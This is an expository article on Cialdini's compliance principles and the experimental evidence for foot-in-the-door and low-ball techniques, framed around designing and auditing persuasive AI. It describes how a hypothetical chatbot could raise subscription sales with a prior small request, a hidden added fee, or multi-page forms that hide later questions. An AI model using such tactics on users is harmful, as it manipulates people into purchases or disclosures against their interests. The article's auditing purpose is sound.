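# Cialdini's compliance principles as a basis for designing and auditing persuasive AI

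## Where the principles come from and how their effects are measured

In social psychology, compliance means doing what someone has asked, whether or not one's beliefs change. Since the 1960s, psychologists have run experiments on ways of asking that make people more likely to say yes. Robert Cialdini, a social psychologist at Arizona State University, grouped these techniques under a few principles, such as the tendency to return favours. Designers of persuasive software use the principles in their work, and researchers use them as a checklist when studying how AI systems influence people.

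A travel chatbot plans a weekend in Lisbon for a user and asks for a thumbs-up if the plan looks good. After the user taps it, the chatbot asks them to buy an annual subscription. Psychologists call this sequence foot-in-the-door, where a small request comes before the target request, the one the asker actually wants granted. A designer would want to know whether the thumbs-up question brings in more subscriptions than asking outright, and how many more. An auditor, who checks how the system influences its users, would want to know that too, along with how often the chatbot uses this sequence and whether it sells subscriptions to people who had good reason to refuse. A large set of transcripts can show how often the chatbot uses the sequence, but not whether the first request made a difference, because no transcript shows what the same user would have done without it.

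A questionnaire about beliefs, given before and after a conversation with a chatbot, can miss compliance altogether, because a user may buy a subscription without thinking any better of it. *Social Influence* (Cialdini and Goldstein, 2004) defines compliance as acquiescence to a request. The request can be implicit, as in a political advertisement that praises a candidate without asking for a vote, so long as the person recognises that they are being urged. Academics usually use "persuasion" to mean changing attitudes or beliefs. When Luttrell asked about the difference in a 2021 podcast interview, *Influence with Robert Cialdini*, Cialdini gave the example of two people choosing a film. One points out that the other chose last week, and the other goes along without changing their opinion of the film. That opinion may change later, because people sometimes conclude that what they agreed to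 must have been a good idea.

### Six principles, then seven

Cialdini began with laboratory experiments, mostly on college students, partly because he was puzzled by how easily salespeople and charity collectors got money out of him. He explains in *Influence* that he could not judge from these experiments how much the effects he found mattered off campus. The persuasion researcher William McGuire, a visiting speaker, suggested watching practitioners, who know what works even when they don't know why.

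Cialdini spent nearly three years learning firsthand how professionals persuade people. *The 7 Principles of Influence* (Cialdini and Eberhardt, 2022) recounts that he answered advertisements for trainees, concealed who he was, and learned how to sell insurance, cars, portrait photography and nutritional supplements. He also got inside advertising and fundraising agencies, read sales manuals, and interviewed police officers who investigated swindles. The Los Angeles Times' *Salesmen Warned of Long-Term Damage From Sleazy Sales Techniques* (1989) reports that he worked as a used-car salesman and sold door to door, but Cialdini told Luttrell that he only trained and accompanied experienced sellers, because he thought it unethical to take people's money for a study.

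Cialdini collected thousands of tactics (he told Luttrell it was hundreds) and concluded that most of them fell into six categories, each based on one psychological principle. His book *Influence* appeared in 1984, sold poorly for three or four years, and has since sold more than five million copies.

Rhoads and Cialdini, in *The Business of Influence*, argue that salespeople are a useful source because they live by getting others to say yes. Those with good methods prosper and teach them to trainees, while bad methods die out. That seems a decent reason to look at what salespeople do, but a weaker reason to believe that any particular method works, because a firm with a good product can prosper for years on a sales script that contributes nothing. Dolinski (2016), in *Techniques of Social Influence*, gives the example of a shoe shop assistant who pretends to have trouble finding the right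 size and then comes back with the last pair. Dolinski sees no better way than an experiment to find out whether this sells more shoes than bringing them out at once. In Cialdini's own programme, which he called full-cycle social psychology, the researcher starts with observation, runs experiments, and then returns to the outside world to see whether the findings hold there.

The definitions below follow Cialdini and Eberhardt, and some of the examples come from *The Science of Persuasion*, a page by Cialdini's company, Influence at Work. The first six principles are the ones in the 1984 book.

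- Reciprocity: people give back to those who have first given to them. Someone who went to a friend's party feels bound to invite the friend to the next one.
- Commitment and consistency: people want to stay in line with what they have already said or done. Someone who has announced a plan to quit smoking finds it awkward to buy cigarettes in front of the same friends.
- Social proof: people follow the lead of those around them, especially those like them. Bartenders put a few dollar bills in the tip jar at the start of a shift, as if earlier customers had left them.
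- Liking: people prefer to say yes to those they like. A guest at a Tupperware party buys plastic boxes from the friend who is hosting it.
- Authority: people follow the lead of experts. A physiotherapist hangs diplomas on the consulting-room wall, and patients take the exercises more seriously.
- Scarcity: people want more of what they can have less of. A shop advertises the "last three days" of a sale.
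- Unity: people prefer to say yes to someone they regard as one of their own. A traveller abroad lends money to a stranger who turns out to come from the same small town.

Cialdini added the principle of unity in *Pre-Suasion* (2016) and included it in the expanded edition of *Influence* in 2021. Luttrell raised the objection with him that similarity already counted as a source of liking. Cialdini replied that shared tastes make a person "like us", whereas shared membership of a family, party or tribe makes them "one of us", and that helping them then feels like helping oneself.

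Cialdini left out one ordinary reason for saying yes, which is that the offer is a good deal. He saw sellers appeal to self-interest all the time but thought it too obvious to need a chapter. Anyone using his list to analyse a sales conversation still needs to consider it, since the Lisbon traveller, for example, may have subscribed because the subscription was cheap.

### Principles and techniques

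A principle is a broad explanation of why people say yes. A technique is a scripted procedure that an experimenter can try on half of a random sample and withhold from the other half. Experiments test techniques, so drawing conclusions about a principle from their results requires further argument.

The same result can be assigned to different principles. In one campus experiment, charity collectors more than doubled their donations by adding that they were students too. Cialdini (2008), in *Turning Persuasion from an Art into a Science*, credits the experiment to Aune and Basil and attributes the effect to liking, because similarity makes people likeable. In the interview with Luttrell, he describes what is evidently the same experiment as a case of unity. Dolinski discusses it in a chapter on the wording of requests. All three accounts give the same script and donations and differ only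 in how they explain the result.

Researchers sometimes try to find out which explanation is right, but progress is slow. In the that's-not-all technique, a seller names an offer and then improves it before the customer has answered, by cutting the price or adding something extra. This looks like reciprocity, since the seller has made a generous gesture, and Cialdini and Goldstein report that a felt obligation to return it explains part of the effect in some situations. But Burger, who introduced the technique to the research literature in 1986, also proposed a broader account in which the first price sets an anchor that makes the second look low. In 1999 Burger and colleagues found that the technique can backfire when the first request is too demanding. This fits the anchor account, because the customer rejects the offer before the better one arrives. Pollock and colleagues argued in 1998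 that customers react without thinking to what looks like a bargain. Their experiments did not test this explanation directly against the anchor account, and it does not by itself predict the backfiring. If a shop sells more with the technique, that is therefore evidence that the technique works, but only weak evidence that reciprocity is the reason.

The same gap makes the principles hard to refute. If a technique fails, a defender can always reply that the script did not engage the principle. Rhoads and Cialdini cite a 1995 study by Cody and colleagues in which each of the six principles raised purchases when clothing-shop staff used it in their sales talk. That is about as direct as support for the whole list gets, but the customers were still responding to particular lines in particular shops.

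Other techniques fit none of the principles well. Dolinski names those that work through emotion, momentary confusion or people's self-regard. In one experiment that Cialdini and Goldstein describe, Dolinski and Nawrat left cards on illegally parked cars in Poland. Some drivers found what looked like a parking ticket under the windscreen wiper, then saw that it was only an advertisement. These relieved drivers complied with a request more often than drivers who found a fake ticket and stayed anxious, or drivers who found an advertisement on the car door and never worried. An auditor who looked only for the seven principles could easily miss a chatbot that frightened people and then reassured them.

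### Measuring an effect

Most compliance experiments have a yes-or-no outcome. The experimenter randomly assigns people to two groups, makes the target request to both but uses the technique on only one, and compares the percentages who comply. Those two percentages are the best figures to look at, because ratios can mislead. Rhoads and Cialdini report that three and a half times as many pedestrians followed a jaywalker in a business suit as followed one in a work shirt. Cialdini gives the result of the same experiment as 350 percent more, which would be four and a half times as many. Neither version includes the percentages.

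To compare many experiments, researchers need a common scale, and a usual choice is the effect size r. It is a correlation between using the technique and getting compliance, and it runs from -1 to 1, with 0 for no effect. For a yes/no outcome and two groups of equal size,

r = (p1 - p0) / (2 × √(p(1 - p)))

where p1 is the compliance rate with the technique, p0 the rate without it, and p the average of the two. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. Score each person 1 or 0 for the technique and 1 or 0 for complying. The covariance of the two scores is then (p1 - p0)/4, the standard deviation of the first score is 1/2, and that of the second is √(p(1 - p)). Dividing the covariance by the product of the standard deviations gives the formula.

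If half of all the people in an experiment comply, √(0.5 × 0.5) is 0.5, the denominator is 1, and r equals the difference between the two groups' compliance rates. An r of .14 then means that 57% of the technique group complied, compared with 43% of the control group. Trafimow (2015), in *The intelligibility of r or r^2 as an effect size statistic*, interprets r in terms of successful predictions. Someone who predicted that everyone in the technique group would comply and everyone else would refuse would be right 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

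The share of variance explained, which is r squared, can make a useful effect seem negligible. An r of .14, for example, explains about 2%. Rosenthal (1982), in *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect*, objected to judging effects this way. An r of .32, then the average effect of psychotherapy, explains "only 10% of the variance" but corresponds to a rise in the success rate from 34% to 66%.

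Thompson and Schumacker (1997) warn that this conversion dramatically distorts effects when success rates are far from 50%. If average compliance is 10%, the full formula converts an r of .14 to a gap of 8.4 points, or about 14% against 6%. The technique has more than doubled compliance even though r is unchanged. Anyone selling subscriptions through a chatbot is likely to see low compliance rates, where a small r can be worth a good deal of money.

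It also matters whether a study measures verbal compliance (agreeing to a request) or behavioural compliance (doing what was asked). Rhoads and Cialdini describe a Chicago restaurant owner whose receptionists stopped saying "please call us if you change your plans" and began asking "will you call us if you change your plans?", then waiting for an answer. No-shows fell from 30% to 10%, but this was one owner's before-and-after comparison with no control group, so other things may have changed too. The way people agree may also matter. In an experiment by Cioffi and Garner, some students volunteered for a project by filling in a form and others by leaving a refusal form blank. Of those who turned up days later, 74% had filled in the form.

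A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average effect. In a 1993 meta-analysis cited by Rhoads and Cialdini, Church found that enclosing a small payment with a postal survey raised the return rate by 65%, or 19 percentage points. Those figures imply a rise from roughly 29% to 48%, or a correlation (r) of about .20 if the groups are equal in size. The effect is the same in each case, but it sounds larger as a 65% increase than as 19 points or an r of .20, so an advertiser and a sceptic would probably quote different figures.

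Publication bias can inflate the average. It arises when researchers and journals publish positive results more often than null ones, and it can be severe in small studies. For example, if a technique truly raises compliance from 43% to 57%, the gap is 14 points, but an experiment with 50 people in each group needs a gap of about 20 points to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If journals print only significant results, every published experiment that supports the technique will overstate its effect, and so will their average.

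A direct replication repeats an earlier study, following its procedure as closely as possible. It helps only if it is large enough and the researchers publish it whatever the outcome. A replication would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that 14-point gap.

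## Foot-in-the-door: the experiments and their replications

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the first foot-in-the-door experiments in 1966, in *Compliance Without Pressure*. They tested whether people who have granted a small request become more likely to grant a large one, even when nobody threatens or pays them. The effect was large in both experiments. Later researchers have mostly found much smaller effects, and some have found none.

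### Soap questions and a household search

For the first experiment, Freedman and Fraser picked women in Palo Alto, California, at random from the telephone directory. A caller from the "California Consumers' Group" asked some of them to answer a few questions about the soaps they used at home. Three days later they got a second call with the target request, which was to let the organisation send five or six men to the house for two hours to count and classify all the household products.

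There were four groups of 36 women, and only the first call differed between them.

| First call | Agreed to the household search |
|---|---|
| The caller asked the soap questions | 52.8% (19 women) |
| The caller asked whether she would answer questions, then said he was only lining up respondents | 33.3% (12 women) |
| The caller described the organisation and its survey and asked for nothing | 27.8% (10 women) |
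| No first call | 22.2% (8 women) |

Comparing the first group with the last gives an r of about .32. The gap is 31 points, but the groups are small, so the estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 52 points.

The two middle groups tested whether contact alone was enough, since a woman who had already spoken to the caller might let his colleagues in because they no longer seemed like strangers. Dolinski concludes that it was not, and that the effect depends on having granted a request. Women who only heard about the organisation agreed to the search hardly more often than women who got no first call, which supports his conclusion. The result is less clear for the women who agreed to answer questions but were never asked any. Twelve of them accepted the search, compared with 19 of those who were asked the questions. That difference is not significant by the usual test,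 so the experiment doesn't establish whether answering the questions has any effect beyond that of agreeing to answer them.

The caller who made the large request also knew which group each woman was in. Someone who expects a yes may ask more warmly or wait a little longer for the answer, and the design does not rule this out.

Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a post on a psychology-teaching blog that reads the 1966 paper closely, highlights how Freedman and Fraser handled refusals. Only about two thirds of the women agreed to answer the soap questions (Dolinski writes that the vast majority did). Freedman and Fraser kept the others in their groups for the analysis, and none of them later agreed to the search. The 19 women in the first group who accepted the search must therefore all have come from the roughly 24 who had agreed to the questions, a rate of about 80%.

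Comparing that 80% with the 22% in the group that got no first call would be a mistake. Women who will answer a stranger's questions are probably more obliging to begin with, and the 22% comes from a group that also includes women who would have refused. Freedman and Fraser kept the refusers in, so the groups they compared differed only by chance before the first call. The gap between their percentages therefore measures the effect of making the small request, whatever the answer. Dividing that 31-point gap by two thirds gives an estimated effect of about 46 points on the women who granted the request, provided that it made no difference to those who refused. Chatbot users who tapped a thumbs-up may likewise have differed beforehand from users who ignored it, so comparing the two groups will probably overstate the effect of the thumbs-up.

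### A small sign and a large one

In the second, more famous experiment, researchers first asked Palo Alto residents either to put a three-inch sign in a window of their home or car or to sign a petition to California's senators. Each request was about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful, which made four versions. About two weeks later, a different person, who did not know what, if anything, each resident had been asked before, asked whether they would allow a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in their front garden for seven to ten days. The sign would hide much of the house. A control group got only this last request.

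In the control group, 16.7% agreed, compared with 76.0% of the residents whom the researchers had earlier asked to display the small safe-driving sign. The other three groups agreed at nearly the same rate: 47.8% for the safe-driving petition, 47.6% for the small sign about California's beauty and 47.4% for the petition about it. Against the control group, r is about .59 for the small safe-driving sign and about .33 for each of the others.

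The three lower figures are in some ways more surprising than the 76%. Someone who has put up a small safe-driving sign has taken a position on safe driving, and a larger sign on the same subject is an obvious next step. A petition about the beauty of California has little to do with an ugly sign about driving. The person asking for the large sign was a stranger in both cases, so the effect did not come from a relationship with that person. Freedman and Fraser thought the first request changed how people saw themselves, an explanation that has long been disputed. Dolinski points out that even the petition and the large sign were related, since both served the public good.

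The analysis again included people who refused the first request. Freedman and Fraser report that about the same number of people agreed to that request in each group, but they don't give the number. Macmillan Learning notes that, according to some later accounts, nearly everyone agreed, but it could not find this claim in Freedman and Fraser's paper.

Only 112 people took part, in five groups, and the control group's 16.7% was four people out of 24. If three more people in that group had agreed, the r of .59 would have fallen to .47. Freedman and Fraser also assigned whole blocks to a condition instead of individual residents. Neighbours tend to resemble one another and may talk about a strange request, so 112 people on shared blocks provide less evidence than 112 unconnected people would.

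### Averages over many experiments

Other researchers soon tested the technique on charitable giving. Pliner and colleagues (1974) asked people in a Toronto suburb to wear something publicising a cancer campaign, and nobody refused. When collectors came round the next day, these people were nearly twice as likely to give money as those who had not received the earlier request. Schwarzwald and colleagues (1983) had people sign a petition for a disabled persons' social club and got more donations from them two weeks later. In one of Dolinski's own experiments, a young man asked passers-by in a Polish city for directions to a street that did not exist. Shortly afterwards, a woman asked them to watch her heavy bag while she visited a friend on the fifth floor. Although they had tried and failed to help the man, 58% agreed, compared with 34% of people who had not been asked for directions (an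 r of about .24).

In *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984) averaged the existing experiments and found an effect of r = .17, even under the best conditions. If overall compliance is 50%, that is a gap of 17 percentage points between people who first got a small request and people who didn't, compared with gaps of 31 and 59 points in Freedman and Fraser's experiments. Other meta-analyses have also tended to find small average effects.

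Dillard and colleagues found that the technique needed a prosocial topic, meaning a request that helps others, such as one for a charity or road safety. Its effect also depended on whether people got an incentive for the first request. Zuckerman and colleagues had shown this in 1979, when they telephoned people to ask for a five-minute interview and called back two days later to ask for a 25-minute one. Among people offered no payment for the short interview, 64% agreed to the long one, compared with 33% of those offered $1.50 for the short interview and 45% of a group that heard only the second request.

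The delay between the two requests seems to matter little. A 1986 meta-analysis by Fern and colleagues, which Dolinski cites, suggests that it also doesn't matter whether the same person makes both requests. Reviewers disagree about whether a larger first request works better. Dillard and colleagues looked for this effect and did not find it, but Burger's 1999 review reports it.

The most recent large review gives a somewhat higher average. In *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (2024), Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues examined when doing something good makes people behave better afterwards and when it makes them behave worse. Of the 217 effects they collected, 37 came from foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests. Across those 37 effects, people who had received a first request were on average 0.44 standard deviations more helpful afterwards (Hedges' g, 95% interval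 0.29 to 0.59). This converts to an r of about .21, using the standard formula r = g / √(g² + 4).

In the other studies where people first did, recalled or imagined something good and then had a chance to do another good thing, the average effect was close to zero (g = 0.03). Since one good deed does not in general lead to another, something particular to foot-in-the-door seems to produce its effect. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that it may be the step from a small request for help to a larger one. Another possible explanation they raise is that researchers who expected consistency but found the opposite in a foot-in-the-door study may not have published it, because there was no literature on "moral licensing" before 2001 in which to do so.

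Two of their checks for this kind of bias show no sign of missing studies. A third does, but correcting for it makes the estimate slightly larger. None of the unpublished results they obtained came from foot-in-the-door studies. Half of the foot-in-the-door samples had 74 people or fewer, and an experiment with 37 people in each group needs a gap of about 23 percentage points in compliance to reach significance when half of all participants comply. Ferguson and colleagues advise treating their averages as upper estimates, which seems right.

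Two other details limit what a designer can conclude from the figure of .21. The review covers only experiments that made both requests in the same session, so it excludes designs like Freedman and Fraser's, with days or weeks in between. The effects also vary considerably across studies, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.35 around the average of 0.44. If the true effects are normally distributed, about one setting in ten has an effect of zero or less.

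### Blood donors

Cialdini and Ascani failed to recruit blood donors with foot-in-the-door in 1976, even though giving blood is highly prosocial and people are usually not paid for agreeing to the first request. Foss and Dempsey (1979), in *Blood Donation and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique*, ran three more experiments to find out why, and recorded both how many students agreed to donate and how many turned up.

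Cialdini and Ascani had made their second request immediately after the first, so perhaps people had no time to start seeing themselves as helpers. In their first experiment, Foss and Dempsey asked students in dormitories to put a Red Cross poster on their door, then asked them to give blood either immediately or three or five days later. Neither the delay nor the poster made a clear difference. Of the students who got the first request, 54% agreed to donate and 26% donated, compared with 53% and 26% in the control group.

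The poster may have been too small a favour. The researchers ran the second experiment by telephone at another university, with three different first requests: answering a few questions about blood donation, displaying the poster, or recruiting four friends as donors. Depending on the first request, between 20% and 31% of students then agreed to give blood, compared with 20% of the control group. Only four of the 135 students in the experiment gave blood.

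The third experiment used the same three requests in person. Verbal compliance was 40% after a first request and 31% without one, again not a significant difference. But 31% of the students with a poster on their door gave blood, significantly more than the 6% in the control group. Foss and Dempsey attributed this difference to previous donors, who were more likely to donate and made up 47% of the poster group and 37% of the control group.

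Their own figures do not support this explanation very well. In that experiment, 24% of previous donors and 8% of the others gave blood, so ten percentage points more previous donors should raise the donation rate by less than two points. The actual gap was 25 points. Chance is a better explanation, because Foss and Dempsey compared nine groups with controls on two outcomes each, and one significant result in 18 comparisons would not be surprising even without any real effect.

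Foss and Dempsey concluded that the technique does not work with blood donation, because giving blood is too demanding for a slight change in self-image to matter. Their data do not support so firm a conclusion. Across the three experiments, 86 of the 225 students who got a first request and could be asked to donate agreed to donate (38%), compared with 27 of 85 in the control groups (32%). The margin of error on that six-point gap is about 12 points either way, so the results are compatible with no effect and also, barely, with the r of .17 that Dillard and colleagues found. Foss and Dempsey acknowledge that their groups, of about 31 people each, were too small to rule out a modest effect. Later work on blood donation has not settled the question, and *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* cites studies on both sides.

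Foss and Dempsey did not worry about small effects because they would be of little practical use in recruiting blood donors. If 12% of people give blood when asked directly, a technique that raises this by a quarter brings in three more donors per hundred, but recruiters have to contact everyone twice. The calculation is different for software because an extra question from a chatbot costs its owner almost nothing.

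They also attributed the technique's reputation to a preference for positive results among journal editors and researchers. That reputation has lasted. Ferguson and colleagues cite Foss and Dempsey's paper as an example of a first request making people more willing to donate blood, which is the opposite of what the paper concludes.

### Poland and Ukraine

Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated the household-search experiment as closely as they could in Poland and Ukraine, in 2003 and again in 2013, and published the results in 2020 as *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*. In 2003 a first request raised compliance in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. Compliance was also lower in 2013 than in 2003. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski remark that nobody has since obtained an effect as large as Freedman and Fraser's.

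This is the most direct check on the original result, and it gave that result little support. The replicators are unlikely to have wanted it to fail, since Dolinski had found the effect in his own experiments. But a significant result in one country and a non-significant one in another do not establish that the technique works only in the first, because two samples can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold by chance.

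The request is also dated. Macmillan Learning asks what woman today would let five or six strange men into her home on the basis of a telephone call. When almost everybody refuses a request, a technique has little room to increase compliance, and any increase is hard to detect. If 3% of people agreed without a first request and 6% agreed with one, the technique would have doubled compliance, but an experiment would need about 750 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Repeating the 1966 procedure exactly may therefore be a poor way to find out whether the technique still works on requests that people might plausibly grant. The repetition does show that a designer cannot treat the 1966 compliance rates, 53% with a first request and 22% without, as a property of the technique.

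### Commercial requests and sign-up forms

Most of the evidence so far concerns favours and good causes, while a chatbot that sells subscriptions asks for money on behalf of a company. In *More Evidence on Interpersonal Yielding*, Reingen and Kernan (1979) tested foot-in-the-door with a commercial request for information and found no significant difference from the control group in the number of people who actually complied. This fits the condition Dillard and colleagues set out a few years later, that the topic has to be prosocial.

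Studies of personal data suggest the opposite. *Tell me more tell me more* describes a laboratory study in which people disclosed more real information about themselves if they had already been asked for it once. An online study gave the same result, and people's concern about privacy did not change.

Ilany-Tzur and Fink (2026), in *Foot-in-the-door Mechanisms for Increasing Information Disclosure Online*, tested two ways of building the technique into a sign-up form: ordering the items from least to most private, and spreading them over several pages. Both increased disclosure in two field experiments, one with a financial technology company and one in a Facebook community for university alumni.

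Jewish Business News (2020) reported figures from an earlier stage of this research, with 2,504 users of Rewire, an online bank in Tel Aviv. The form asked for country, full name, phone number and email address. The ascending order increased sign-ups by 35%, and the separate pages by 55%. The 55% increase corresponds to an r of about .13 if 20% of visitors signed up on the ordinary form, and about .03 if 2% did.

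These results come from a real business with a large sample, which makes them more relevant to software than most psychology experiments from the 1970s, but they are not a clean test of foot-in-the-door. Someone who sees a single long page knows from the start that the bank wants a phone number, while someone on the first of several pages may not. Separate pages could increase sign-ups by hiding the later questions or making the form look shorter, even if giving one's country doesn't affect one's willingness to give a phone number. The distinction hardly matters to a bank that only wants more sign-ups, but an auditor would object to hiding later questions for different reasons than to starting with an easy one.

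### How large an effect to expect

An r between .10 and .15 is probably a sensible planning figure for a request that helps others, takes a moderate amount of time or money, and follows a small unpaid favour. It is lower than the averages of .17 and .21 because the first applies under the best conditions and the second is an upper estimate. If about half of the people say yes, an experiment would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an r of .10.

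For demanding requests such as blood donation, the best guess is that making a small request first raises compliance by a few percentage points, though zero effect is a serious possibility. There is no dependable average for commercial requests. The one commercial field experiment with a separate first request found no reliable effect, and the gains from sign-up forms may have other causes.

A designer also can't apply an r directly to a product that few people buy. If 2% of all users in an experiment subscribe, r cannot exceed about .14, even if every subscriber had received the technique. A better assumption is that the technique multiplies the odds of a yes by a similar factor at any starting rate. An r of .10 to .15 at 50% compliance multiplies the odds by about 1.5 to 1.8, which would raise a 2% subscription rate to between 3% and 3.6%. Even that is optimistic for the travel chatbot,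 because the r comes from charitable requests and the chatbot is making a sale.

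## Why an earlier yes might matter: self-image, consistency and the low-ball

Freedman and Fraser suggested that someone who grants a small favour may come to see themselves as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing". Daryl Bem developed this idea into self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their own attitudes partly from their own behaviour.

The theory would explain the household search as follows. A woman answers a stranger's questions about soap. With no payment or threat to explain why she answered, she concludes that she is someone who helps with this kind of thing. When the caller asks to send men round to count her household products, saying yes fits her new view of herself.

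If someone has an obvious outside reason for the first yes, she learns little about herself from it, and the effect should shrink. Zuckerman and colleagues found this when they paid people for the first interview. Dolinski (2009), in *People in a freezer*, cites a similar finding by DeJong and Musilli that the effect was weaker when the first request came from a disabled person, whom people may feel bound to help anyway.

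A refusal should have the opposite effect, because people who refuse may conclude that they are not especially helpful. Snyder and Cunningham tested this in 1975 by making either a small first request or one too large for most people to grant. Later, 51.9% of the first group and 21.9% of the second agreed to a moderate request, compared with 33.3% of a control group that heard only the moderate request. Self-perception theory predicts the direction of both differences. But an outrageous first request could also make people wary of the next one without changing how they see themselves. Self-perception alone also cannot explain door-in-the-face, covered in the next section, in which refusing a large request makes people more likely to grant a smaller one.

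### Looking for the change in self-image

These experiments measured compliance and inferred the change in self-image. Dolinski reports that attempts to observe the change itself have usually failed, and knows of only one success, by Burger and Caldwell in 2003. Their experimenter left the room, supposedly to fetch forgotten materials. Meanwhile, an accomplice posing as another participant asked the real participant to write and sign a short statement to the authorities about homelessness. The experimenter then returned with questionnaires, including one about altruism. Several days later, someone else telephoned the participant to ask for help with a campaign for the homeless.

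People who had written the statement rated themselves as more altruistic, and those with higher ratings were more likely to agree to help. The second finding is only a correlation, since people who were already more helpful would probably rate themselves higher and also say yes more often. Dolinski adds that the questionnaire may have produced the change by making people think about their character. Researchers have detected such changes immediately after the first request, but not when they measured later, such as the next day.

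Dolinski mainly objects that self-perception theory treats people as if nothing happened to them between the two requests. To find out how many other requests people receive, he asked 12 students in Warsaw to keep a diary for four days. They recorded an average of 9.3 requests a day, from telling someone the time to lending money, and granted 76% of them. Another 12 students sent a text message every time someone asked them for something. They averaged 11.8 requests a day and granted 62%.

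In foot-in-the-door experiments, the two requests were 4.4 days apart on average, according to a 1983 meta-analysis that Dolinski cites. At the students' rates, a participant would receive 40 to 50 other requests in that time and refuse 10 to 20 of them. If every yes and no changed people's self-image, it would shift several times a day, but other research finds that most people's self-image is stable.

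The samples are tiny, but the argument doesn't depend on exact numbers. It doesn't quite rule out self-perception, because people in the control group get everyday requests too, so those in the other group have still given one extra yes on average. But one extra yes among dozens of answers should have only a small effect, and that effect should fade as more requests arrive. The evidence that delay matters little is therefore hard to reconcile with the theory.

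A defender could reply that putting up a sign for a stranger is better evidence of what a person is like than telling someone the time. Dolinski answers that Freedman and Fraser found a strong effect even when the two requests had little in common. Many experiments also use a questionnaire as the first request, and nine of the 12 diary students had been asked to fill one in during those four days. His objection seems convincing against a lasting change in general self-image, but weaker against a brief or very specific one.

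### Several processes at once

Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, argues that no single process explains the technique. He identifies six that a first request can set off: self-perception, reactance, conformity, consistency, attributions and commitment. Reactance, the urge to resist when one feels pushed, lowers compliance, while a more helpful self-image or a sense of commitment raises it. The net effect depends on how strongly a procedure triggers each process, so the technique can work in one experiment, do nothing in another and backfire in a third.

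One experiment found that an earlier yes can reduce later compliance. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) made a larger request to people who had agreed to a small one. The larger request came either immediately or two days later, from either the same person or a different one. Three of the four combinations produced more compliance than in a control group that heard only the larger request. When the same person asked again immediately, compliance was lower than in the control group.

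Self-perception theory does not predict this drop, since these people had agreed to the first request like the others. Burger's account can explain it, because someone who has just done a favour may resent the same person asking for a bigger one. They have less reason to resent a request that comes two days later or from a different person. If the researchers left out people who refused the small request, the comparison favours the technique, which makes the drop more striking and the three increases less so.

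Ferguson and colleagues found a clearly positive average effect in experiments that all made both requests in one session, so the reversal is not a general rule about quick second requests. An account with six processes can also explain almost any result afterwards, so it is useful only if researchers can use it to predict which process will dominate.

### The low-ball

*The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) illustrates the low-ball technique with a car sale. The customer and the salesperson agree on a price. The salesperson then pretends to discover that the owner would lose money at that price, and raises it by $500. If the technique works, more customers accept the higher price than would have if they had heard it from the start.

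Foot-in-the-door uses two separate requests, and people have often carried out the first before they hear the second. The low-ball uses only one request, and the seller raises the cost after the customer has agreed to it but before they have carried it out. The travel chatbot would be using a low-ball if it got a user to agree to a €40 subscription and then added a €6 booking fee at the payment stage.

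Cialdini and colleagues published the first experiments on the low-ball technique in 1978. In the first, they asked students to take part in a study that began at seven in the morning. The control group heard the time before answering, while the low-ball group heard it only after agreeing. Of the 34 students in the low-ball group, including those who refused at the outset, 18 turned up (53%), compared with 7 of the 29 in the control group (24%). In the second experiment, 6 of 10 people in the low-ball group complied, compared with 2 of 10 in the control group. In the third, 29 of 48 complied, compared with 15 of 48 in the control group.

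Burger and Caputo combined 19 comparisons from published studies and found that 53.7% of people in the low-ball groups complied, compared with 32.6% in the control groups (r = .21). Comparing each low-ball group with its own control group, and giving larger studies more weight, yields a similar average gap of about 22 percentage points, so differences in compliance rates and group sizes between studies did not distort the pooled result. Publication bias is a bigger worry, because the analysis includes only published articles and does not test for missing ones.

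The size of the price rise seems to matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues (1989) asked everyone to donate a total of $2. When they began by asking for $1.50, 40.5% gave the full amount, compared with 18.9% when they began with $1 and 10.8% when they began with 50 cents. In the control group, which was asked for the full $2 immediately, 26.3% gave. With fewer than 40 people in each group, none of the three rates differs significantly from the control group's, but the decline across the three is statistically significant.

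In the five comparisons where the cost rose by at least half, the low-ball groups complied slightly less often than the control groups (27.6% against 35.5%), but the difference was not significant. Motes and Woodside studied buyers in two of these comparisons, and 3 of 40 people in their low-ball groups complied, compared with 6 of 40 controls. Burger and Caputo suggest that a steep rise may provoke reactance or push the cost outside the range that the original cost made seem reasonable. Nobody has tested either explanation directly.

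### Commitment to the act or to the person

Cialdini and colleagues thought that agreeing commits people to the act, so someone who has decided to buy a car sticks with that decision when the price rises. They noted that the low-ball worked only when people had been free to refuse the first offer. Burger and Petty proposed in 1981 that people instead feel committed to the person who asked, because backing out would let that person down. A third possibility is self-presentation, in which people accept the higher price to avoid looking insincere or cheap.

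Burger and Caputo observe that the free-choice finding fits all three explanations, since people who never had a choice have made no promise and have no inconsistency to be embarrassed about. Burger and Petty's experiments are more informative because the effect shrank or disappeared when a different person announced the worse terms. This counts against the explanation that people are committed only to the act, since in that case it should not have mattered who made the announcement. But it does not distinguish loyalty to the first person from concern about looking bad in front of them.

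Burger and Cornelius (2003) interrupted some people before they could answer the first offer. These people later accepted the less favorable terms less often than those who had agreed aloud. This result supports the self-presentation explanation, but it also fits the others, because saying yes aloud may strengthen a commitment. Burger and Caputo think all three processes probably contribute.

The low-ball and foot-in-the-door may work differently, even though Cialdini groups both under commitment and consistency. Freedman and Fraser found their largest foot-in-the-door effects when a different person made the second request, which is hard to explain as loyalty to the first requester.

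### Testing cognitive dissonance in 39 laboratories

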